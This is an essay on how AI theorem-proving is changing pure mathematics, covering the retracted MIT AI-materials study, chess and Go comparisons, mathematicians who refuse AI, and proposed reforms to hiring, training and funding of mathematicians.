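For six months there seemed to be much better evidence about scientists. In November 2024 an MIT doctoral student in economics posted *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, which described 1,018 scientists at an unnamed American company's laboratory. The company had supposedly given an AI tool for designing materials to randomly chosen teams at different times. The paper said that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials, but 82% of scientists became less satisfied with their work, mainly because they used less of their creativity and skill.

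People wanted this kind of evidence because it concerned real researchers in their own jobs, and the random timing meant that the tool had probably caused the changes. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two of MIT's best-known economists, praised the paper, and newspapers reported it. In January 2025 a computer scientist with experience in materials science raised doubts about it with Acemoglu and Autor, who took the matter to MIT. In May the university announced that it had "no confidence in the veracity of the research" and asked for the paper to be withdrawn from arXiv. It did not say what its review had found, citing student privacy.

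The 82% figure still turns up in articles about AI and work, but the study behind it is unreliable. The study isn't evidence that scientists are unhappy with AI, or that they are happy with it. The paper's detailed statistics made it look trustworthy, but outsiders couldn't check the data without knowing the company's name.

### Chess and Go

People still play chess although computers are stronger, and Baker expects mathematicians to keep doing mathematics for the same reason. Chess.com passed 100 million members in December 2022, 25 years after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. That figure counts accounts, many of them inactive, and the pandemic and the television series *The Queen's Gambit* helped raise it, but it is still good evidence that strong machines don't destroy interest in a game.

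Less is known about how many people play Go. The International Go Federation estimated in 2016 that about 20 million people played, but DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol that same year, so the estimate can't show whether the number changed afterwards. The evidence about how well professionals play is better. Minkyu Shin and colleagues analyzed 5.8 million moves from 1950 to 2021 in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023). After AI became stronger than people, players made markedly better decisions and tried more new moves.

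Lee, one of the greatest players in history, lost four of five games to AlphaGo. He retired in 2019, telling the Yonhap news agency that even if he became the best, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated". He had also fallen out with South Korea's professional Go association, so AI may not have been his only reason. An ordinary player would have less reason to give up, because she has always known that thousands of people could beat her.

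The comparison between chess and mathematics fails in two ways. Unlike an average chess player, who was never the best at anything, an average mathematician was the first person in the world to prove her own modest theorems. A model that proves a conjecture also leaves mathematicians with one fewer open problem, whereas a chess program doesn't reduce the number of games people can play. Baker replies that he has dozens of problems that public models can't solve and could easily think of harder ones, but that helps only if he can solve some of them before a model does.

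Other differences also make mathematics harder to preserve as a human contest:

- Chess has spectators, who can follow a game and pay to watch it through sponsors and advertising. Hardly anyone can follow a research paper.
- Tournaments ban help from computers and enforce the ban. In 2019 officials caught a grandmaster using a phone in a toilet, and he later lost his title. A mathematician may work on a problem for three years, mostly at home, so nobody could supervise her.
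- Most chess players pay for their own hobby, but universities and governments pay for most research in pure mathematics. An evening is enough for a game of chess, while reaching the frontier of a mathematical field can take ten years of nearly full-time study.

Weinreich himself asks how mathematicians could argue for public funding if research no longer requires them. If mathematics is worth doing for its own sake, that explains why mathematicians would want to do it, but not why taxpayers should fund them. Braverman argues that taxpayers should do so because people who can think mathematically will have to keep control of a world in which machines do most of the thinking. He adds that the cost is small, since the United States has only about 8,000 academic research mathematicians. His argument supports training many people in mathematics, but it doesn't clearly show that they all need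 to do research.

Go also appears in a much worse argument, which Boston Review sets out as a syllogism: AI solved Go, Go is a game, mathematics is also a game, so AI will "solve" mathematics. The conclusion doesn't follow, because AI could master one game and fail at another. AI's later success with famous conjectures doesn't make the reasoning valid, and neither argument from Go shows whether people will still want to do mathematics.

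### Mathematicians who work without AI

Some mathematicians have decided not to use AI at all. Scholze said at the Heidelberg Laureate Forum that he will not use it and will "die on that hill". Weinreich suggests that others might call themselves "AI vegetarian" or "AI vegan", depending on how much they give up.

About 150 mathematicians wrote to Weinreich after he circulated his essay, which led to the founding of the Association for Human Mathematics on 9 September. Membership is free and open to anyone. The Association for Human Mathematics (2026) asks members to commit publicly not to work for AI companies and not to publish text generated by AI models. They can also commit to abstaining from AI in core mathematical activities. The association is also working on policies for teaching, hiring and journals.

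By 21 October, the group had 1,008 members, of whom 654 had given up AI in their research, according to Actu Alt Plus' *Pourquoi 1 008 mathématiciens refusent l’IA d’OpenAI* (2026). About 8,000 people had endorsed the Fields medalists' declaration by late September, but it doesn't call for anyone to change how they work. Roughly twelve people had therefore endorsed the declaration for each person who had publicly given up AI in their research, although others may avoid AI without joining the group.

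People join the Association for Human Mathematics for different reasons. Buzzard, who has talked to some members, mentions worries about mathematics, the planet and what AI might do to humanity. The association argues that mathematical progress needs expertise that people develop by writing and thinking carefully, and that automation undermines that expertise. A mathematician who wants to keep her own skills, or simply enjoys working things out, has a good reason not to use AI even if everyone else does.

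Whether it is wrong to refuse a useful tool depends on what the tool is for. Tasmin discusses an example from her friend Marcel Goh, a doctoral student at McGill University. An AI tool lets a doctor see twice as many patients and makes his diagnoses accurate 50% more often, so he could correctly diagnose 36 of 40 patients a day instead of 12 of 20. Goh and Tasmin think it would be wrong for him to refuse it. They see most mathematicians as more like an artist who could use AI to make a picture in a day instead of a week, and whose duty to use it is much less clear.

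That seems right for most pure mathematics, but we can't always tell in advance which theorems will matter to other people. Tasmin makes an exception for work such as quantum error correction, which could help to build useful computers. Refusing AI can also conflict with a mathematician's own aims if it leaves them understanding less. Baker thinks the main point of mathematics is to improve human understanding, and says AI has helped him understand ideas that interest him.

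Refusal could also be a form of protest. Tasmin argues that AI companies depend on mathematicians to check and write up their results, so withholding that help would give the profession some power. She doesn't object to mathematicians using AI if they decide to do so collectively. The day after OpenAI released its October collection, AHM urged mathematicians to stop working with the company. Such a boycott needs many participants, especially among the few specialists who can judge a given proof. A mathematician who stops using ChatGPT on her own keeps the pleasure of finding her own proofs, but she won't stop OpenAI's models from proving theorems.

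## Hiring, training and promotion in pure mathematics

A mathematician who enjoys finding her own proofs may still need a university job. Departments have long hired mainly by looking at the theorems applicants have proved. AI makes those theorems weaker evidence of an applicant's ability, and it also solves many of the problems on which students used to learn research.

### The theorem economy

According to Bessis, the unwritten rules of the theorem economy are that definitions are worth nothing, expository writing counts against its author, and the best jobs go to whoever proved the hardest theorems. To show he is not exaggerating, he quotes the number theorist G. H. Hardy, who wrote in his memoir that exposition "is work for second-rate minds". Replying to a reader, Bessis said more mildly that many mathematicians are happy to value teaching and exposition but still defer to theorem-proving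 when they hire. He added that there are few large prizes or prestigious careers for anything else.

Bessis's main example is his own career. He considers his paper on Garside categories, a topic in algebra, his most innovative. The hard part was finding the right definitions, after which the main theorem took only a few pages to prove. He never sent the paper to a journal, though other mathematicians have cited it dozens of times and a 700-page book uses its language. He became well known for a different paper, in the *Annals of Mathematics*, which used one of those definitions to settle a classical conjecture. He calls the David who solved the conjecture "a social parasite" of the David who wrote the definitions, whom he considers a much better mathematician.

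Hiring and promotion committees found theorems convenient because they could count them. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, calls theorems the countable part of mathematics and says they were always the residue of the work rather than its product. Theorems also impress outsiders. Goedecke (2026), in *AI is breaking our proxies for expertise*, points out that solving a famous puzzle is easy to understand and hard to do, whereas hardly anyone can tell whether a new concept is good.

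The system also allowed unknown mathematicians to succeed, a virtue that Bessis leaves out of his complaint. In 2013 Yitang Zhang, a little-known lecturer at the University of New Hampshire, proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than 70 million, and he soon became a full professor. Other mathematicians could see that his result was extraordinary without knowing or liking him.

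### How AI weakens the evidence

Suppose 100 strong and 100 weak applicants compete for a post, and everyone who can write a certain kind of paper does so. Without AI, 80 of the strong applicants and 20 of the weak ones can write one, so an applicant with such a paper has an 80% chance of being strong. If AI raises those numbers to 95 and 90, the chance falls to 95/185, or about 51%, barely higher than the 50% chance for an applicant picked at random.

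Asking for more papers doesn't help much. If each paper is independent evidence, three papers used to raise the probability to 98%, but with AI they raise it to only 54%. An applicant would need 26 papers to reach the 80% that one paper used to give. In practice 26 wouldn't be enough, because papers that one person writes with one model aren't independent.

These numbers apply only to problems that a model can solve, and Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, points out that AI is far from solving everything. If 30% of strong applicants and 3% of weak ones could solve a problem on which every model fails, solving it would raise the probability that an applicant is strong to 91%. But few people early in their careers will have such a result, and a committee would have to know what models, including unreleased ones, could do when the applicant proved it.

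A theorem from 2022 is as good evidence of its author's ability as it ever was, because no AI system could have found it at the time. Someone who finished a doctorate that year can point to her thesis as evidence, but someone who finishes in 2027 may have done equally good work without being able to show that it was her own.

Abundance also affects how much people admire a theorem. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and, later that day, OpenAI released separate proofs of Valiant's conjecture, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s (Aaronson 2026). Two days later, Aaronson wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis "already feels like last week’s news". He had also almost forgotten an AI-assisted paper by Yupan Liu on quantum interactive proofs, which had appeared days before and would have been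 a top result of 2025. One person's memory in an extraordinary week is weak evidence, but Aaronson follows the field more closely than most members of hiring committees do. If he can almost forget a result like Liu's, a young mathematician can't count on a good theorem to make people remember her.

### Learning on problems that a model can solve

A good problem for a doctoral student has to be open, hard enough to teach the student something, and easy enough to finish in about four years. Goldberg thinks it has become very difficult, and probably impossible, to find one. She writes that next month's model can probably do in minutes whatever a student can do in four years of hard thought. The deep problems that AI can't yet approach are likely to take decades, which is too long for a thesis.

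Computational Complexity's *Centaur Math* (2026) describes how its author used to reassure new students who felt they had to compete with famous theoretical computer scientists such as Richard Karp and Avi Wigderson. He told them that Karp and Wigderson have limited time, so a student can work on problems they don't work on, or think about one for longer than they can. He finds it hard to say the same about Claude and ChatGPT.

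*AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (Cainelli, Iraci and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the kind of problem involved. On a 3-by-3 grid, exactly five paths go from the bottom left corner to the top right by steps up or to the right without dropping below the diagonal. A polynomial from algebra, 1 + 2q + q² + q³, splits these five paths into groups of 1, 2, 1 and 1. The task is to find a natural rule that explains the groups for grids of every size, and here the rule is to count the whole squares between the path and the diagonal. Such problems suit a beginner, who can start by working out small cases by hand, but some are very hard. Mathematicians took eight years to find the rule for a two-variable version of this one.

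Cainelli and colleagues collected 29 open problems of this type and gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra two hours for each. OpenAI's researchers also tried the problems and obtained proposed solutions to several. Solutions to two of the problems were published before the paper was finished, one by a team that included Iraci. Someone still has to decide whether a proposed rule explains anything or merely fits the numbers. An expert can usually tell by looking, but Cainelli and colleagues found that an AI judge often could too.

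A problem can still teach a student something after a model has solved it. Undergraduates learn from exercises whose answers are in the back of the book, and a supervisor could give a doctoral student a solved problem without showing her the solution. The student would still have to work without knowing whether the statement is true, which exercises rarely teach. But she would lose the chance to publish, and with it the evidence she needs to get a job. If departments hired people for what they had learned, much of Goldberg's problem would go away, although the student might still find it hard to care about a question that a model has already answered.

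In the longer term, Goldberg worries that nobody will be left to have new ideas. She expects AI solutions to dominate mathematics for about 20 years, after which further progress will depend on people. She gives no basis for the figure, and the unit distance proof is evidence against her belief that AI can't supply the key ideas. But her argument doesn't depend entirely on that belief, because people would also need mathematical skill to understand what AI produces. Someone who gets a permanent post at 35 will be 55 after those 20 years, so the knowledge would survive, but few younger people would have learned it. Goldberg agrees that some young mathematicians should move to more applied problems, as people often suggest to her, but she wants at least a small group to keep the skills of pure mathematics alive.

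In September departments began to discuss the problem together. Harvard CMSA's *CMSA Summit on PhD math education in the age of AI* (2026) announced a two-day, invitation-only workshop, and Goldberg includes the summit's report in her reading list on the crisis.

Few figures exist on how many people are leaving. Goldberg says that many young people are, but gives no number. According to Boston Review, the United States lost 200 doctoral places in mathematics this year. This doesn't show that AI is putting students off, because the losses came from cuts to graduate programs and the essay dates from June, before the most dramatic AI results. The advice given to people deciding whether to apply is also hard to use. Washington University in St. Louis' *What Happens to Mathematicians When AI Can Do the Math?* says that AI will make some positions more valuable and others fragile, which helps only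 if applicants can predict which will be which six years from now.

### What reformers propose

Most of the reforms would either give committees different evidence or change what they reward:

- Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, want hiring and graduate education to rely more on talks, discussion, oral examinations, mentoring and collaborative work. They think papers alone should no longer decide the matter, and that the profession should give up its "ownership culture" of priority and publication records.
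- Tao wants some of the prestige of finding the first proof to go to people who verify and explain proofs.
- Goldberg would judge people by how well they explain mathematics in lectures and interviews, and by recommendations. She would also ask applicants to describe their main contribution, and might limit the number of papers a committee considers.
- Weinreich wants departments to reserve some posts for mathematicians who avoid AI, and to give AI-free papers more weight in decisions about tenure, the permanent post that usually follows several years of probation.

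All four reforms respond to a weakness in the present system, but a committee must also have the resources to carry out a reform and be able to apply it fairly and prevent cheating.

### The cost of talking to everyone

If two examiners each spend an hour reading an applicant's work and an hour questioning her, each applicant takes four hours of examiners' time. Examining 600 applicants for one post would take 2,400 hours, more than a year's work for one person. Examining a shortlist of 15 would take only 60 hours, but the committee would have to choose the 15 in some other way.

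A hiring committee would probably use papers and letters to choose which applicants to examine, and these have become weak evidence. Even a superb examination can't identify outstanding applicants who weren't shortlisted. If six of the 600 applicants are outstanding and the papers reveal almost nothing about who they are, a shortlist of 15 has only about a 14% chance of including any of them.

Departments could share the work, since most applicants apply to many of them. If 100 departments jointly examined 3,000 applicants once a year and all used the results, each department would contribute 120 hours. That is manageable, but one bad day could then ruin an applicant's chances everywhere, and one panel's taste would influence a generation of appointments. Letting each applicant take the examination twice, before different panels, would reduce both risks but double the hours.

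Etingof and Gerovitch's proposal is much easier to apply to people who are already in the department. Before a tenure decision, members of the department have usually spent years hearing the candidate speak, teaching alongside her and asking her questions. A supervisor knows even more about a doctoral student. Sustained interaction could therefore replace much of the evidence from papers in promotion and training quite soon. Hiring is harder to change because nobody in the department has met most of the applicants.

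Limiting the number of papers saves the committee time. In the invented example, cutting an applicant's list from ten papers to three only lowers the probability that she is strong from 63% to 54%. The committee loses little information and can read the remaining three properly, though it still won't know who came up with the ideas in them.

### Whom the reforms would favor

When papers become less informative, committees may rely more on other evidence, such as where an applicant studied and who recommended her. Recommendations are therefore the part of Goldberg's proposal most likely to favor the well connected. A supervisor who has watched a student work for five years may know better than anyone whether she can do research, but a committee will trust the letter more if it knows the supervisor. Someone like Zhang, who was little known and whose career had stalled, would do badly.

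Using mentoring and collaboration as evidence has a similar drawback, because it favors students whose departments can pay for travel and whose supervisors introduce them to the right people. Talks also reward confidence and fluent English.

Examinations can be fairer if everyone is allowed to take them. Gamburd mentions the École Polytechnique in Paris, which admitted students by examination at a time when men who were not of high birth, such as the tailor's son Joseph Fourier, could rise through mathematics. But the school did not admit women, so Sophie Germain had to follow Lagrange's course from lecture notes under a man's name. A modern panel could at least consist of people who have never met the applicant, and ask every applicant the same kind of questions.

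Rewarding explanations could favor people who are already famous. Tao's explanation of the Jacobian counterexample reached many readers partly because he wrote it, and an equally good one by an unknown student might have gone unnoticed. A limit on papers, by contrast, tends to reduce the advantage of applicants who can pay for the best AI systems and produce more papers with them.

### What an applicant could fake

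Tao's reform has the same problem as the system it would replace, because a model can write a clear explanation too. Rewarding someone for publishing a good explanation still makes sense, because it helps readers. But a committee that wants to know what a candidate can do has to hear her explain the proof herself and answer questions. A model could also write the description of a main contribution that Goldberg would ask for, so the committee would have to question the candidate about that as well.

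Weinreich raises a different objection to Tao's reform, that checking a flood of AI-generated papers "doesn’t sound prestigious. It sounds boring." This is fair to checking, which proof assistants can increasingly do, but less fair to explanation, which some people enjoy and which takes talent to do well. His better point is that a profession can't make people admire something by announcing that it is admirable, and in mathematics the attempt would go against a tradition at least as old as Hardy.

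An oral examination would be much harder to fake, provided it took place in person and without devices. An applicant might spend months with an AI tutor preparing to answer questions about a proof she did not find, but by then she would understand the proof, which is what the questions are meant to test. To test whether she can also find things out for herself, the examiners could give her an unfamiliar problem and watch how she approaches it. Even a fairly crude test would be useful. If 70% of strong applicants and 30% of weak ones passed, a pass would raise the probability that the applicant with the AI-era paper is strong from 51% to 71%. However, an hour at a blackboard is very different from a year of research, and the examination would miss some people who think well but slowly.

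Weinreich's reserved posts would be the easiest reform to cheat. An applicant could gain a salary for life by promising not to use AI, and nobody could check what she did at home, so the post might go to whoever was most willing to lie. Honest applicants would also struggle to know what they were promising. Goldberg, for example, won't join a project if her co-authors plan to give a model the research question, but she is happy for them to use AI to search the literature or draw diagrams, and she sees many gray areas in between.

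Goldberg rejects Weinreich's larger aim because she doesn't think mathematicians could or should resolve not to use a useful technology. Reserved posts might still provide the small group of skilled people she wants to preserve. A department could do this more reliably by reserving posts for people who show in an examination that they can work without AI, and not asking what they use the rest of the time.

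### Hanson's objection

The economist Robin Hanson has raised a more basic objection to all such reforms, which is that mathematicians agree on how to judge proofs but on little else. If a department hires the person with the deepest understanding instead of the person with the best theorems, its members may have no common standard to apply and could end up choosing on the basis of fashion and friendship.

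Goedecke invents the "Goedecke set", all the natural numbers whose digits add up to a prime, and asks who cares. Anyone can define a new concept, but he thinks finding out which concepts matter takes years or decades of hard work. A hiring committee has only a few weeks to decide. Bessis's definitions proved valuable when other people built on them, but that was too late to help him get his first job.

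Mathematicians agreed on whether a proof was correct, but not on whether a good theorem in geometry was worth more than a good theorem in number theory, and committees often had to make such comparisons. Braverman says that mathematicians used to avoid questions of taste and prestige because they could make most decisions using a familiar scoreboard of goals and barriers. He thinks deciding what counts as good research is now a central part of their job.

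Braverman is right that only mathematicians can judge whose understanding is deepest, but they may not agree with one another. They have no agreed standard to start from, as they did with famous open problems. Mathematicians agreed that the Riemann hypothesis was important without knowing who might solve it, so nobody could accuse them of inflating its value to help a friend.

Hanson's objection is much stronger against rewarding new concepts than against testing whether someone understands a proof. An examiner can ask where the argument uses a certain assumption, or what goes wrong in a particular example, and any specialist would accept the same answers. Departments could find out how far this agreement extends by having two panels hear the same 20 applicants and rank them separately. If the panels usually put the same people near the top, hiring by examination would be much less arbitrary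 than Hanson's objection implies, and if they didn't, the choice would depend heavily on who was on the panel.

Theoretical computer scientists have started to ask one another how FOCS, one of their field's two leading conferences, should change now that machines are better at proving theorems. Aaronson advertised a survey on this question when he introduced Braverman's essay.

### Who would pay for explanation

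Pure mathematicians have long found it hard to justify their work to funding agencies. András Juhász of Oxford explains in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that the subject lies on the border between science and art. People developed much of it because they found it beautiful, and practical uses sometimes turned up later. He thinks mathematics should aim to enlarge public knowledge and understanding, whoever makes the discoveries, rather than preserve unsolved problems to keep a familiar way of working. This aim is sensible, but it deprives mathematicians of their best publicity, which is that one of them has solved a problem nobody else could.

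A contributor to Boston Review reports that "understand" appears in the abstracts of nine out of ten grant proposals that their department sent to the US National Science Foundation this year. This shows that applicants think they should promise understanding, though reviewers may still have chosen among the proposals by their theorems.

Tao argues for paying for explanations because practical uses depend on good textbooks. In the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026), he says that engineers and physicists won't dig through recent papers in the *Annals*: "They want the textbooks." Suppose a mathematician spends a year on an explanation, at a cost of $150,000, and it saves each of 2,000 readers ten hours. If an hour of their time is worth $50, the explanation is worth $1 million, but no single reader would pay more than $500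 for it, and most would pay nothing once it is public. This is the usual argument for public funding, and it applies to explanations at least as well as to theorems.

If a model can write an explanation for $100 that is as good as a person's, a funder who cares only about the readers will pay for the model. Campante (2026), in *AI being great at math makes human mathematicians more valuable, not less*, argues that knowledge is of little use unless people understand it well enough to apply it, so experts who can work out what an AI has done may become more valuable even as AI erodes their expertise. That could well happen while AI proofs remain hard to follow. But companies will pay experts to explain only the results they need, which leaves out most of pure mathematics.

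Etingof and Gerovitch give several reasons to expect funding for pure mathematics to continue anyway. Donors gave some endowments for academic mathematics, and universities generally can't spend them on anything else. Society has long paid for pure mathematics because it values the knowledge. Universities change slowly, and students still want human teachers, as they did after excellent free lectures appeared online.

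Teaching is probably the most dependable of these, because it brings in students and their fees every year, whereas an endowment protects only the posts it already supports. But a university that needs teachers doesn't have to give them time for research. It could replace a professor who teaches two courses with a lecturer who teaches six. Mathematicians would then need to argue that people explain a subject better if they also do research in it. Many mathematicians believe this, but a university's accountants may want evidence.

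AI companies could also pay to train mathematicians. Boston Review calculates that the combined market value of the ventures automating mathematics would fund 200 doctoral students a year for 500 years, or 100,000 in all. The companies couldn't spend their market value this way, but the comparison shows how little training mathematicians costs relative to it. They trained their models on definitions and textbooks that mathematicians wrote, so they have an interest in keeping that work going, but each company would benefit just as much if a competitor paid for it.
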